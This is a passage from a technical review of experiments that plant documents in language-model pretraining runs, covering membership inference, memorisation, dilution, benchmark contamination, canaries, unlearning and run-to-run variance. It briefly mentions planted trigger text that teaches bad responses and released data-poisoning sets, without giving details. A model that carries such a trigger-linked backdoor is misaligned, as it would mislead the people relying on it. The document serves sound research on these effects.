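Better scoring helps with some kinds of document. Spillover had raised the scores of held-out arXiv papers, so a single threshold for all sources has to be high enough to exclude them. With a separate threshold for each source, the share of members caught rises from 3.8% to 16.5% overall, and to 52% for Stack Exchange posts. Planting a post had about the same effect as planting an arXiv paper, but the posts' scores varied much less. Banaei and colleagues also tried dividing each document's gain by its standard error, calculated from the variation between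 its tokens. This raised the share caught to 8.8% with a single threshold and 31.4% with separate thresholds. They added these refinements after setting a protocol with the plain gain as the only score, so the improvements need confirmation on new data.

Scoring more of a document helps only up to a point. For arXiv papers with at least 4,096 tokens, scoring only the first 16 tokens gave an AUC of 0.587, and scoring 4,096 gave 0.726. Scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from differences between papers.

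Training more control models doesn't solve the problem either. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They used the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which compares a model's score on a document with the scores of reference models that did and did not train on it. With 128 reference models, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size when the target model had trained on its data once. Using 256 reference models improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Repeating the data had a larger effect. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the training set and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, for the same total number of tokens.

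*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the attack's precision falls substantially when a realistically small share of the tested documents were in the training data and the models do not overfit. The attack's scores still ranked documents usefully, so they are better suited to choosing documents for closer inspection than to deciding whether a particular document was in the training data.

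### Why a dozen documents can be enough

The same scores can give strong evidence about a collection, because uncertainty about an average shrinks as documents are added. Let d be the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is approximately

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)².

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate and 0.842 to 80% power. In the OLMo 2 study, d was 0.71, so n is about 12.3, which rounds up to 13 pairs. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their data, 81% of the draws gave a significant result. They also compared groups of unpaired documents by average score, and the AUC rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.949 for groups of 10 and 0.990 for groups of 20.

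*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) introduced this kind of test for language models, using the example of a writer who suspects that a developer trained on their books. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the 2024 paper argues that a single document's membership in the training data is almost undetectable, but that combining weak evidence over a whole dataset is much easier.

The test works only if the writer can supply comparable texts that were definitely not in the training data, such as unpublished chapters from the same period. Banaei and colleagues instead compared 13 arXiv papers, which neither model had trained on, with held-out Stack Exchange posts. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Spillover had raised the papers' scores much more than the posts' scores, so adding more papers would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

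### How close the control has to be

An outsider who wants to test a released model rarely has a control with the same seed. Banaei and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with two substitute controls. One was AI2's mid-training run with seed 42069, which started from the same checkpoint and used the same data in a different order. The other was the starting checkpoint, which had no mid-training. They also tested scores that use only the treated model.

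| Comparison model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control with the same seed | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Control with another seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Starting checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None (log-likelihood alone) | 0.519 | 1.4% | not reported |

The control with another seed kept

(0.745 − 0.5) / (0.767 − 0.5) = 92%

of the advantage over guessing. It did so well because changing the seed had little effect on individual documents. On texts that nobody had planted, AI2's two runs differed by only 0.0001 nats per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. Both documents in a pair carry this noise, so the difference between them gains a variance of 2 × 0.0075², which is about 12% of the existing variance of 0.0309². The standard deviation rises to about 0.0327 and d falls to 0.0221/0.0327 = 0.68, the value that Banaei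 and colleagues found. Most of the variation comes from the treated model, where planting thousands of documents had affected some texts more than others, and no choice of control removes it.

This result is more favourable to matched seeds than the evidence from full reruns. The same-seed comparison was slightly less noisy, which suggests that the treated run stayed closer to its same-seed control than to the run with another seed. But the matched runs had only a short final stage in which to separate, with a learning rate that fell to zero. Two models trained separately from random weights could differ much more on individual documents.

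The starting checkpoint is a poor control because it lacks all the mid-training, so its difference from the treated model also includes everything learned from the other 50 billion tokens. Without a comparison model, the score mostly reflects how difficult a document is, and the pairing had made members and non-members equally difficult. The best score computed from the treated model alone reached an AUC of only 0.566.

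The comparison with another seed is encouraging for researchers planning a study of average retention. If AI2 had released only one of its runs, an experiment on the other seed would have needed just one more pair of documents. An outsider would have more trouble reproducing the data mixture, which was identical in both of AI2's runs.

### More copies and later forgetting

In some groups of arXiv papers, Banaei and colleagues planted several copies of each paper. The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the dose:

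| Copies | Effect (nats per token) | Effect per copy | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.0198 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.0201 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.0199 | 79% |

The effect reached 0.328 with 16 copies and 0.726 with 32, with no sign of levelling off. Most papers became individually detectable between four and eight copies. The detection rates for repeated papers are rough, because each number of copies had only about 100 pairs and the threshold depended on one or two held-out papers. Even with eight copies, if members made up 0.2% of the population, only 13% of flagged papers would be true members.

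When a document appears also matters, but the finished model hardly shows it. At the end of training, documents planted early had almost the same effect as those planted late. This looks as if the model had forgotten nothing over as many as 45 billion tokens. To test this, Banaei and colleagues scored every document under the 24 checkpoints of each run. The effect stayed at zero until a document's turn came, jumped, and then declined:

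- For documents planted in the first 4,000 updates, the effect peaked at 0.0843 and 21% of it remained at the end, which is about 0.018.
- For documents planted after update 20,000, it peaked at 0.0217 and 82% remained, which is also about 0.018.

Documents planted early in training were learned more strongly but had longer to be forgotten. These two effects nearly cancelled with this learning-rate schedule, but they might not with another. The checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart, so the first measurement came about 500 updates after planting on average and missed the peak. More was therefore forgotten than these figures suggest.

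Lesci and colleagues found the same strong early learning and later forgetting in Pythia, but there the most recent sequences kept a clear advantage at the end. In both cases, testing only the final model would not have revealed how much it had forgotten. Saving checkpoints and scoring the planted documents at each one takes few resources compared with the training. It also provides a check on the data, because an effect that appears before a document's first planned copy means something has gone wrong with the data or the comparison.

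### What remains after post-training

Most people use a model only after post-training, which could in principle erase the traces of a planted document. Banaei and colleagues post-trained both the treated model and the control with AI2's recipe, using the same examples, order and seeds. Using AI2's released assistant as the control would have saved a post-training run, but its post-training settings differed from theirs.

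The average effect fell from 0.0221 to 0.0155 after supervised fine-tuning, rose to 0.0199 after preference optimisation, and was 0.0196, or 89% of its original size, after reinforcement learning. Detection worsened more, with the AUC falling from 0.767 to 0.697, because the differences between documents became more variable. By the formula above, a test on a collection would need about 21 pairs instead of 13.

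Post-training also changed which documents showed the effect. The correlation between a pair's difference before and after the full recipe was only 0.32. Stack Exchange posts, the easiest documents to identify before post-training, lost most of their advantage when their AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745. Researchers therefore can't assume that the documents the base model retains best will also stand out in the assistant.

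## Putting many doses and several experiments into one treated run

The planted documents in the OLMo 2 study made up only 0.135% of the run's tokens, so the run had room for much more. With that much room, researchers can plant texts at several doses to measure how retention grows with repetition, or study several unrelated questions at once. Training once instead of ten times saves much compute, but the results are valid only if the planted texts don't interfere with one another.

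### A dose-response curve from one run

To measure a dose-response curve, researchers collect comparable texts, shuffle them and assign each one a dose, including a dose of zero. After training, they average a score Y, such as log-likelihood, over the texts at each dose. The estimated effect of k copies is

E(k) = mean Y(texts planted k times) − mean Y(texts planted 0 times).

Chance has to decide the doses because text that is heavily repeated on the web is often also simple or formulaic.

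The texts at dose zero are an internal control. Subtracting their score removes the average effect of drift and spillover without a second run. A control run still helps, because one group may happen to contain slightly easier texts. Researchers can subtract the E(k) of the control model, which trained on none of the texts, from the E(k) of the treated model.

High doses use up most of the planted tokens. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues used doses of 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, with fewer levels for small datasets. For every text at the top dose, they had about 2 at a dose of 64, 5 at 16, 10 each at 4 and 1, and 28 at zero. Only one text in 56 therefore got the top dose, but those texts made up about half of all planted copies. A small group was enough at the top dose because a model that has memorised nearly every text in the group gives much the same result for each. At doses 0 and 1, where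 differences are small, the researchers aimed for more than 1,000 texts per dataset.

Texts at dose zero can't serve as a control if they overlap with planted ones. One of Hubble's benchmarks, ELLie, tests whether models understand sentences with omitted words. Many of its items share a first sentence and differ only in the question that follows, but Wei and colleagues assigned each item to a dose separately. The control models scored close to 0%, while the treated models scored above 50% even on items at dose zero, because they had trained on other items with the same first sentence. The researchers had to discard ELLie as evidence about dilution. Giving the same dose to all items that share a first sentence would have avoided the problem.

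### The Hubble models

Hubble's core is a 2 × 2 × 2 design. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and train on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with or without the planted texts. This gives eight models, or four pairs. The shorter runs use the first 100 billion tokens of the longer ones, and all four treated models train on the same planted texts at the same doses.

The planted texts represent three kinds of risk. For copyright, Wei and colleagues used 1,000-character passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, and one sentence from each of many paraphrase pairs. For privacy, they used invented biographies, the openings of European court judgments, and chat logs with random usernames. For test contamination, they used items from seven benchmarks.

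They also trained 13 models on 100 billion tokens each, all but one with 1 billion parameters. Six varied when the planted texts appeared, three contained the texts for only one of the three risks, two replaced some texts with paraphrases, and two had more or fewer layers. A 1-billion-parameter run of this length took 1,130 GPU-hours, and an 8-billion-parameter run took 7,620. The whole project used about 200,000 GPU-hours.

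Each combination of settings has only one model, so part of any difference between model sizes or corpus sizes is drift. This is a minor concern for large effects that recur across model sizes and types of text, but a serious one for small effects, such as a 32-layer model memorising slightly more than a 16-layer model with the same number of parameters.

### Longer training, earlier planting and larger models

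When Wei and colleagues spread the same copies over 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, retention rose more slowly with dose on nearly all their tests. They call this dilution. A text with a dose of 16 appeared about every 3,000 updates in the shorter runs and about every 14,900 in the longer ones, which left more time for forgetting between copies.

Wei and colleagues conclude that retention depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. If only this ratio mattered, 64 copies in 500 billion tokens would be retained as well as about 13 copies in 100 billion. Two corpus sizes show the direction of the effect but are too few to establish this exact rule. Protecting sensitive text by dilution also takes a lot of compute, since training on five times as many tokens takes five times as much. For most developers, the protection will be a side benefit of training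 longer.

In the six timing runs, the researchers put all the copies into one half or one quarter of training. The model that received them in the first quarter showed no detectable memorisation by the end of training. The model that received them in the last quarter retained more than the ordinary treated model, even though the learning rate had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by the time the first copies appeared.

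Checkpoints saved every 2,000 updates show how this happened. For texts planted 256 times, retention rose as the copies arrived, peaked after the last one, and then declined. In the OLMo 2 study, stronger early learning and longer forgetting cancelled out by the end of training, but in Hubble they did not. Wei and colleagues advise developers to put sensitive text early in training, but this protects only the finished model. A released checkpoint from the end of the first quarter of training would still reveal the text.

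Larger models need fewer copies to retain a text. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing planted texts from those at dose zero by their log-likelihood under the treated model, after training on 500 billion tokens. The exam questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects.

| Dose | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Exam questions, 1B | Exam questions, 8B |
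|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 | 0.575 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The larger model at a dose of 16 does as well as the smaller one at 64 on book passages, better on exam questions and slightly worse on biographies. Eight times as many parameters therefore had roughly the same effect as four times as many copies.

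### Known answers for membership inference and unlearning

Because the researchers know every text's dose, Hubble can show whether a membership inference method works. The eight-billion-parameter control model, which trained on none of the texts, provides a check. Its AUCs for the same groups ranged from 0.459 to 0.545, so the groups were balanced, but chance alone can move an AUC by about 0.05. For book passages planted once, the larger treated model scored 0.539 and its control scored 0.522, so planting does not explain most of the treated model's small margin above 0.5.

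Wei and colleagues also compared four detection methods. MinK%++ performed best overall. It focuses on the least expected tokens in a text and compares the probability of each with the model's probabilities for other tokens. For exam questions planted four times, it raised the larger model's AUC from 0.628 to 0.731. But for book passages planted 256 times, it reached only 0.949, while plain log-likelihood reached 1. A benchmark with a single dose could therefore rank the methods in either order.

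Unlearning methods try to remove particular texts from a trained model without harming the rest. Researchers usually lack a model that shows what success looks like, but Hubble's control comes close to one. Wei and colleagues tried to erase half of the texts planted 256 times in the largest treated model. A perfect method would reduce the model's performance on the erased half to the control's level and leave it unchanged on the other half and on the texts at dose zero.

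None of the three methods tested achieved this. All of them weakened the model on the texts it should have kept as well as on those it should have forgotten. Testing only the half meant to be forgotten would have made the methods look much more successful.

### Why the choice of test matters

Whether a model counts as having memorised a text depends on the test. The eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned a significantly higher likelihood than its control to Wikipedia passages planted four times. When Wei and colleagues gave both models the first 50 tokens of a passage and asked them to continue, the models began to differ only for passages planted 16 times. In a copyright dispute, one side could cite the higher likelihood as evidence of memorisation, and the other could cite the model's failure to recite the text.

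The biographies show that a model can retain a fact without producing it on request. Each contains details such as a birthplace, university, email address and a long random identification number. When given the rest of a biography, the model could pick out missing details with nearly 100% accuracy after only 16 copies, but it did much worse when given only the name. It could complete the identification number from the preceding text but could not produce it from the name. Wei and colleagues therefore treat all their results as lower bounds on what the models retain.

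Planting paraphrases instead of exact copies lowered accuracy from 100% to 89% on questions that supplied the rest of a biography. But on questions that supplied only the name, the eight-billion-parameter model did better at high doses when trained on paraphrases. Varied wording seems to help a model connect a fact to a person, while exact repetition seems to tie the fact more closely to one passage.

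### Contaminated test questions

One copy of each question and its answer was enough to raise accuracy on three of Hubble's benchmarks after 100 billion tokens of training: PopQA, which consists of trivia questions, and HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. Accuracy is an average over many questions, so it can rise even though texts planted once were hard to detect.

Planting some questions did little to improve performance on questions at dose zero. On these, the treated models made small gains over their controls on PopQA and in some settings of HellaSwag, but did worse on WinoGrande and no better elsewhere.

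In each WinoGrande item, a model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two nouns. The items come in pairs with opposite answers. For example, one item might read "The jug did not fit in the cupboard because the ___ was too large", and its partner would end in "too small". Wei and colleagues planted at most one item from each pair and tested the models on both. The treated models did worse on the partners of planted items than on unrelated new items. They had apparently learned to associate a sentence with an answer, and that answer was wrong when one word changed.

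They also planted some WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions and tested them as sentences to complete. Accuracy in the completion format fell as the dose rose. Contamination can lower a score as well as raise it, so researchers who look only for inflated scores may miss it.

### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single retraining of OLMo-2-1B, which took 15 days on eight GPUs. Ten separate runs would have taken 150 days on the same machine.

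| Experiment | Tokens changed |
|---|---|
| Invented facts, with the dose adjusted during training | 26 million |
| Synthetic mathematics problems | 180 million |
| Benchmark questions with their answers | 106 million |
| Conversations with and without canaries | 246 million |
| Removal of sequences that a model can recite | 1.1 billion |
| Random noise added to the numerical form of tokens | 210 million |
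| Text that teaches bad responses to a trigger | 235 million |
| Whole batches replaced with similar text | 19 million |
| News articles for unlearning research | 152 million |
| Ordinary text replaced with other ordinary text | 1.5 billion |

These changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the run. About 2.6 billion of those tokens came from the same shuffled corpus as the rest of the training data, so text or noise of a different kind made up only about 0.55% of the run.

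For the contamination experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk used questions from seven benchmarks. They planted 8,000 questions four times each, 5,000 questions 12 times, 2,000 questions 36 times and another 2,000 questions 144 times, and held out 10,000. Contamination raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point at four copies and 19 points at 144.

The smaller effect, a 1-point gap, could easily be chance, because with accuracy near 55%, the standard error of the difference between groups of 8,000 and 10,000 questions is about 0.75 points. In a related test, they planted questions only early in training, between roughly 30 and 60 billion tokens. At the end of the run, the effect was significant at the lowest and highest doses but not in between. They suspect that the group with the lowest dose happened to contain easier questions. Subtracting the control model's scores for the same groups would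 correct for this.

A single pair of runs can be enough to detect a large effect, as with the mathematics problems. The planted problems needed at most ten steps to solve. On new one-step problems, the treated model scored 99.6% and the control 39.2%, a gap far too large to come from ordinary variation between runs. On 11-step problems, longer than any in the training data, the treated model scored 7.2% and the control 4.6%, while random guessing would score 4.3%. Bordt and Pawelczyk report that the treated model can solve longer problems than those it trained on. With about 8,000 test problems, sampling error is unlikely to explain the 2.6-point gap, but one pair cannot rule out drift.

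Their experiment on invented facts cannot give a dose-response curve, because the adjustments during training gave the model the most text when it had learned the least. It instead estimates how much text was enough. After 26 million tokens of paraphrases of four texts, the model answered 25% of the questions about them correctly.

In the removal experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk found 1,000 sequences that the control could complete word for word at step 90,000, and removed every exact copy from the treated run's data. The treated model still completed 74.4% of the sequences. Many were software licences and other standard wording, and near-copies of these presumably remained in the data.

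### How closely the control matched

Both models started from the same weights and trained on the same batches, apart from the experiments. Their learning rates differed only in the last 10,000 updates, when the treated run's rate fell to zero while AI2's was still close to its peak. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore took AI2's checkpoint at step 90,000 and trained it for the same 10,000 updates, with the same decline in learning rate but without the experiments.

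The control thus matches the treated run throughout. The training losses support this, since the two runs' losses rose and fell together from batch to batch both halfway through training and at 70%. The researchers also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters, but these have no such control because AI2 released no OLMo 2 models of those sizes. Conclusions about them have to rely on held-out texts within each run.

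General performance hardly changed. Loss on new text was 2.6100 for the treated model and 2.6088 for the control. On the 10,000 held-out benchmark questions, the treated model scored 55.15% and the control 55.51%. If exactly one model was right on 15% of the questions, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.4 points, so question sampling alone could produce a gap this large. The comparison rules out serious damage to general ability, but it gives little information about behaviours that a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

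### Which canaries work best

Researchers who audit a model for privacy want canaries that leave a clear trace after few exposures. To compare several kinds, Bordt and Pawelczyk divided conversations from a public dialogue collection into 29 groups of 4,000 and held out another 34,907. In most groups they added 1, 8 or 32 tokens to the end of each conversation. These tokens were random, rare in the training data, or those to which the OLMo model assigned the lowest probability at that point. They inserted each conversation into the training data 1, 4 or 16 times.

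Rare tokens were the easiest to detect, followed by the model's least likely tokens and then random ones. Panda and colleagues had found the same order when they fine-tuned a model. Rare tokens presumably leave a clear trace because so little other text trains the model on them. Raising the dose from 1 to 16 doubled the measured risk for a single rare token, and the other kinds gave a clear signal only at a dose of 16.

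All 4,000 conversations in each group ended with the same rare token, so the model trained on that ending thousands of times even in the groups planted once. The result shows how well this kind of canary works when an auditor plants a large batch, but a single conversation with a rare ending could behave differently.

For texts that appeared only once, random noise was a more sensitive marker than a single rare token. The researchers added the noise to the texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network, and recorded it. After training, they tested whether the gradient of the model's loss aligned with the recorded noise more than chance would explain. Ordinary log-likelihood on unmarked conversations gave no useful signal.

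The two methods suit different users. Adding noise to embeddings requires control of the training program, and the test requires access to the model's gradients, so a developer could use the first method for an internal audit. A writer who wants to know whether a company has trained on their website can only plant text.

### When experiments are independent

Combining experiments works if the result of each would have been the same in a run of its own. Bordt and Pawelczyk define this formally. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i in a run that contains the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if

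Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

for every experiment i and every set T of the others. Accuracy on contaminated questions, for example, should not depend on whether the run also contains canaries, mathematics problems or both. The definition compares distributions because even identical runs can give different results.

Checking this completely would take at least one run for each combination of experiments, and ten experiments have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The researchers offer two kinds of evidence that need fewer runs. Five of their experiments repeated earlier studies that had trained models for a single purpose, and all five gave similar results. This is reassuring, but it could miss even large interactions between experiments, because the models differed and the comparisons were mostly qualitative. For example, rare tokens could remain the best canaries even if another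 experiment had halved the effect of every kind of canary.

Their other evidence comes from a test that they call continual pretraining dependence testing. It uses short branches from an existing checkpoint:

1. Train the checkpoint for 100 updates, with data from one experiment in place of about 1% of the text.
2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, not only the one whose data was added.
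3. Repeat this for each experiment, then once more with all their data together.

The results form a table with a row for each branch and a column for each outcome. Entries on the diagonal show each experiment's effect on its own outcome, and the other entries show its effect on the other experiments' outcomes. If the experiments do not interact, only the diagonal should differ from zero, and the branch with all the data should match the diagonal in every column.

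Bordt and Pawelczyk applied the test to ten benchmarks they expected to overlap, to show that it can find interactions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. Many other pairs also affected each other. Training on all ten together raised scores more, on average, than training on each alone.

They then tested nine of their own ten experiments and found no significant interactions. The result was the same with a much later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On the benchmarks, the pattern of interactions also stayed the same when they spread the data over 50 or 500 updates.

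### What a short test can miss

The removal experiment was the only one they could not test. The checkpoint had already trained on the sequences, so leaving them out for 100 more updates would have changed almost nothing, as with other removals from a branch.

Small interactions can also go undetected. To measure normal fluctuations, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a checkpoint for 2,000 updates without any experiment and recorded 20 scores for each outcome. They counted a result as significant only if it fell outside an interval twice as wide as the gap between the highest and lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that gap averages about 3.7 standard deviations, so an interaction has to be about that large, half the interval's width, to count as significant. This keeps false alarms rare, but the test would usually miss a real interaction of two or three standard deviations.

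The short branches also show only immediate effects. They contained about 2 million tokens of mathematics problems, for example, while the full run contained 180 million. They might miss interactions that begin only after the model has learned a good deal from both experiments. They may also show interactions that later fade. In the short test, training on one benchmark often raised scores on others, yet after the full run the treated model was no better than the control on held-out questions from the benchmarks it had trained on. The comparison is inexact because the selections of questions differed, but it suggests that the short branches exaggerate some kinds of interaction.

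Hubble provides a slower and more realistic test. Wei and colleagues trained three one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, one with only the copyright texts, one with only the privacy texts, and one with only the benchmark items. On its own kind of text, each behaved much like the model trained on all three. Because these runs cover all of pretraining, they can reveal interactions that build up gradually. Together they took about 3,400 GPU-hours.

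They cannot reveal interactions between texts for the same kind of risk, since those texts stayed together in every run. Interactions are most likely between such texts, as the overlapping ELLie items show. The comparison also uses only one run of each type, so it is better at detecting a large change in a whole dose-response curve than a small shift at one dose.

### Which interventions need separate runs

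Experiments that could affect the same behaviour should not share a run. If researchers plant both the apologetic forum posts and a set of customer-service transcripts, and the model's apology rate rises from 10% to 14%, either source could have caused the rise.

With four runs, containing neither source, only the posts, only the transcripts, and both, researchers can estimate each effect. They can also estimate the interaction,

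[Y(both) − Y(posts)] − [Y(transcripts) − Y(neither)],

which is the amount by which the posts change the effect of the transcripts. If the transcripts add 2 points on their own but only 0.5 points when the posts are also present, the interaction is −1.5 points. Each Y still varies from run to run, so a reliable estimate may require several runs of each type.

Large interventions also need their own run. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that changing a significant share of the data may alter the model's overall behaviour and therefore the results of every other experiment. In short branches, replacing 5% of the text with mathematics problems or trigger text slightly worsened the model's loss on ordinary text.

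Removals and insertions can share a run only if the inserted material does not restore what the removals took out. Before training, Bordt and Pawelczyk searched the data from all their other experiments for the 1,000 removed sequences. If they had removed facts instead of exact wording, they would also have had to search that data for paraphrases.

### Planted data in a production-scale model

Despite these savings, few open training runs contain planned experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that developers fear harming an expensive model. Apertus, a family of open multilingual models from a Swiss project, is an exception. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues describe the models in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (2025). The models have 8 and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens, which included text for research on memorisation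 and data poisoning. The project released its book passages, poisoned text and canaries as separate datasets.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the models rarely recited training text word for word, even after 128 exposures. They attribute this to the Goldfish loss, which leaves out some tokens so that the model never trains on every token of a passage. But 128 copies in 15 trillion tokens is less than one copy per 100 billion tokens. If Hubble's findings about dilution extend to this scale, ordinary training might also have produced little recitation, although the model's larger size would tend to increase it. The project released no matching model trained with the ordinary loss, so the Apertus models alone cannot show how much the Goldfish loss reduced recitation.

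## Measuring run-to-run variance and choosing the number of runs

A treated run can include ten experiments, but it provides only one observation of how a set of documents changes the model's general behaviour. How much researchers can conclude from that observation depends on how much the behaviour varies between runs on the same data. They need to estimate this variation for the outcome they plan to measure, because it can be more than ten times as large for one outcome as for another.

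### Variation differs between outcomes

Researchers usually express run-to-run variation as σ, the standard deviation of a score over runs of one recipe with different seeds. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates σ for models with 400 million parameters, using five trained on web pages cleaned with its own tool and five trained on the same pages cleaned with an existing tool, UltraX. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-billion-parameter run repeated with three seeds. The table shows these results with the refusal figure from the 150-model study described earlier.

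| Outcome | Parameters | Runs | σ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 3 billion | 3 | 0.25 |
| Core, an average of 22 tasks | 400 million | 5 per corpus | 0.36 and 0.39 |
| BLiMP, a grammar test | 3 billion | 3 | 0.8 |
| BLiMP items on words such as "any" and "ever" | 3 billion | 3 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial prompts that the model did not refuse | 1 billion | 75, each post-trained twice | 3.44 |

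Averages over many tasks vary least between runs, because a run that scores high on some tasks by chance often scores low on others. A narrow test can vary a lot even when the full benchmark looks stable. For example, if a document set raised scores on the "any" and "ever" items by 4 points, the effect would be hard to distinguish from a change of seed, but a 4-point rise in the ten-benchmark average would be unmistakable.

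These estimates of σ are rough. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for σ after three runs extends from about half to more than six times the estimate. After five runs it extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and after ten from 0.7 to 1.8 times.

PolyPythias offers ten runs per size. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds but individual answers were not. They measured agreement between two models with Cohen's κ,

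κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for identical answers. On multiple-choice questions, κ settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement on four-option questions is 25%, this means the models gave the same answer to 62.5% of them. Researchers who look through a pair for questions that the treated model answers differently will therefore find many, whatever the documents contained.

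In two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, training loss spiked and accuracy dropped sharply. If one of them had been the treated run in a single pair, its researchers could easily have blamed the documents. Researchers should choose a rule for handling such failures before training and apply it to both conditions. Discarding failed runs is risky because the documents may have caused the failure. Reporting the result with and without the affected pairs avoids having to decide whether to exclude them. Statistics of the weights showed that these two runs were unusual long before their scores fell. However, van der Wal and colleagues could not predict final performance reliably until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, which was too late to save much compute.

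Their measures of gender bias varied widely across seeds. They suspect that small or poorly written tests caused much of this variation, rather than real differences in bias. A paired experiment on bias would have the same problem, so researchers should check how much a test's scores vary across released seeds before relying on it.

To be a useful outcome, a benchmark needs signal, meaning real differences in score between better and worse models, as well as a small σ. The PolyPythias models did no better than guessing on four of the eight benchmarks tested, so documents that harmed a model could hardly lower those scores. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman et al., 2025) compared 30 benchmarks on 375 open models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio led to more reliable decisions from small-scale experiments.

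Repeated runs of larger models are rare. Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each with a different seed, and tested them on 13 benchmarks. According to van der Wal and colleagues, each run covered 210 billion tokens, but the checkpoints are not public. Other researchers therefore cannot use them to estimate σ for a new outcome, such as how often a model apologises.

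### Noise from checkpoints, prompts and answers

The score of a single run also depends on which checkpoint researchers test, which prompts they choose and which answers the model happens to generate. With c checkpoints, m prompts and k answers per prompt, the variance of the measured score is approximately

σ²(run) + σ²(checkpoint)/c + σ²(prompt)/m + σ²(answer)/(m × k).

If both models in a pair answer the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty that affect both models equally cancel out. The rest of the prompt term comes from prompts that are easier for one model than the other.

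Checkpoint noise can reverse a result. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared treated and control runs in 12 combinations of model size and training corpus, first at the final checkpoint and then averaged over six checkpoints from the second half of training. Both methods gave the same direction of effect on the ten-benchmark average in all 12 combinations, but they gave opposite directions on BLiMP in six. In one of these, the treated model was 2.93 points ahead at the final checkpoint but 0.28 points behind when averaged over the six checkpoints.

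Heineman and colleagues also found that averaging over checkpoints consistently reduces noise, and that leaving out the noisiest subtasks makes a combined benchmark more reliable. In a paired experiment, though, the average should include only checkpoints saved after the last planted document. Earlier checkpoints have not trained on all the planted text, so including them would dilute the effect. Nearby checkpoints also tend to share fluctuations, so averaging six of them removes less noise than the formula implies.

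Accuracy changes only when a model's preferred answer changes, so it misses a shift from 60% to 90% confidence in the correct option. Madaan and colleagues scored every benchmark with both a discrete measure, such as accuracy, and a continuous one based on the probabilities the model gave to answers. Doing the same in a paired experiment takes no extra training.

These methods reduce every term except the one for runs. Suppose σ(run) is 3.44 points and researchers give each model 5,000 prompts once, with a refusal rate near 50%. Prompts and answers contribute a standard error of about 0.7 points, making the total standard error 3.51. Doubling the prompts lowers the total to 3.48, while averaging two runs lowers it to 2.48.

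### When a shared seed helps

Let Tᵢ and Cᵢ be the scores of the treated and control runs in pair i. Suppose both have standard deviation σ over seeds, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The variance of their difference is

Var(Tᵢ − Cᵢ) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Averaging over n independent pairs divides this by n:

Var(mean difference) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

If a seed that produces a high score without the documents also tends to produce one with them, the correlation ρ is positive and the subtraction removes some of the noise. At ρ = 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with unrelated seeds, the same reduction as doubling the number of pairs. At ρ = 0, sharing a seed adds no precision, and if ρ is negative, the matched comparison is noisier than one between unrelated seeds.

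For full runs from random weights, ρ may be close to zero, since reruns with the same seed agreed only slightly more on refusals than runs with different seeds. For branches, ρ could be much higher. If each pair branches from a checkpoint of a different model, both runs in the pair inherit that checkpoint's peculiarities, and subtracting one run's result from the other's removes much of their effect.

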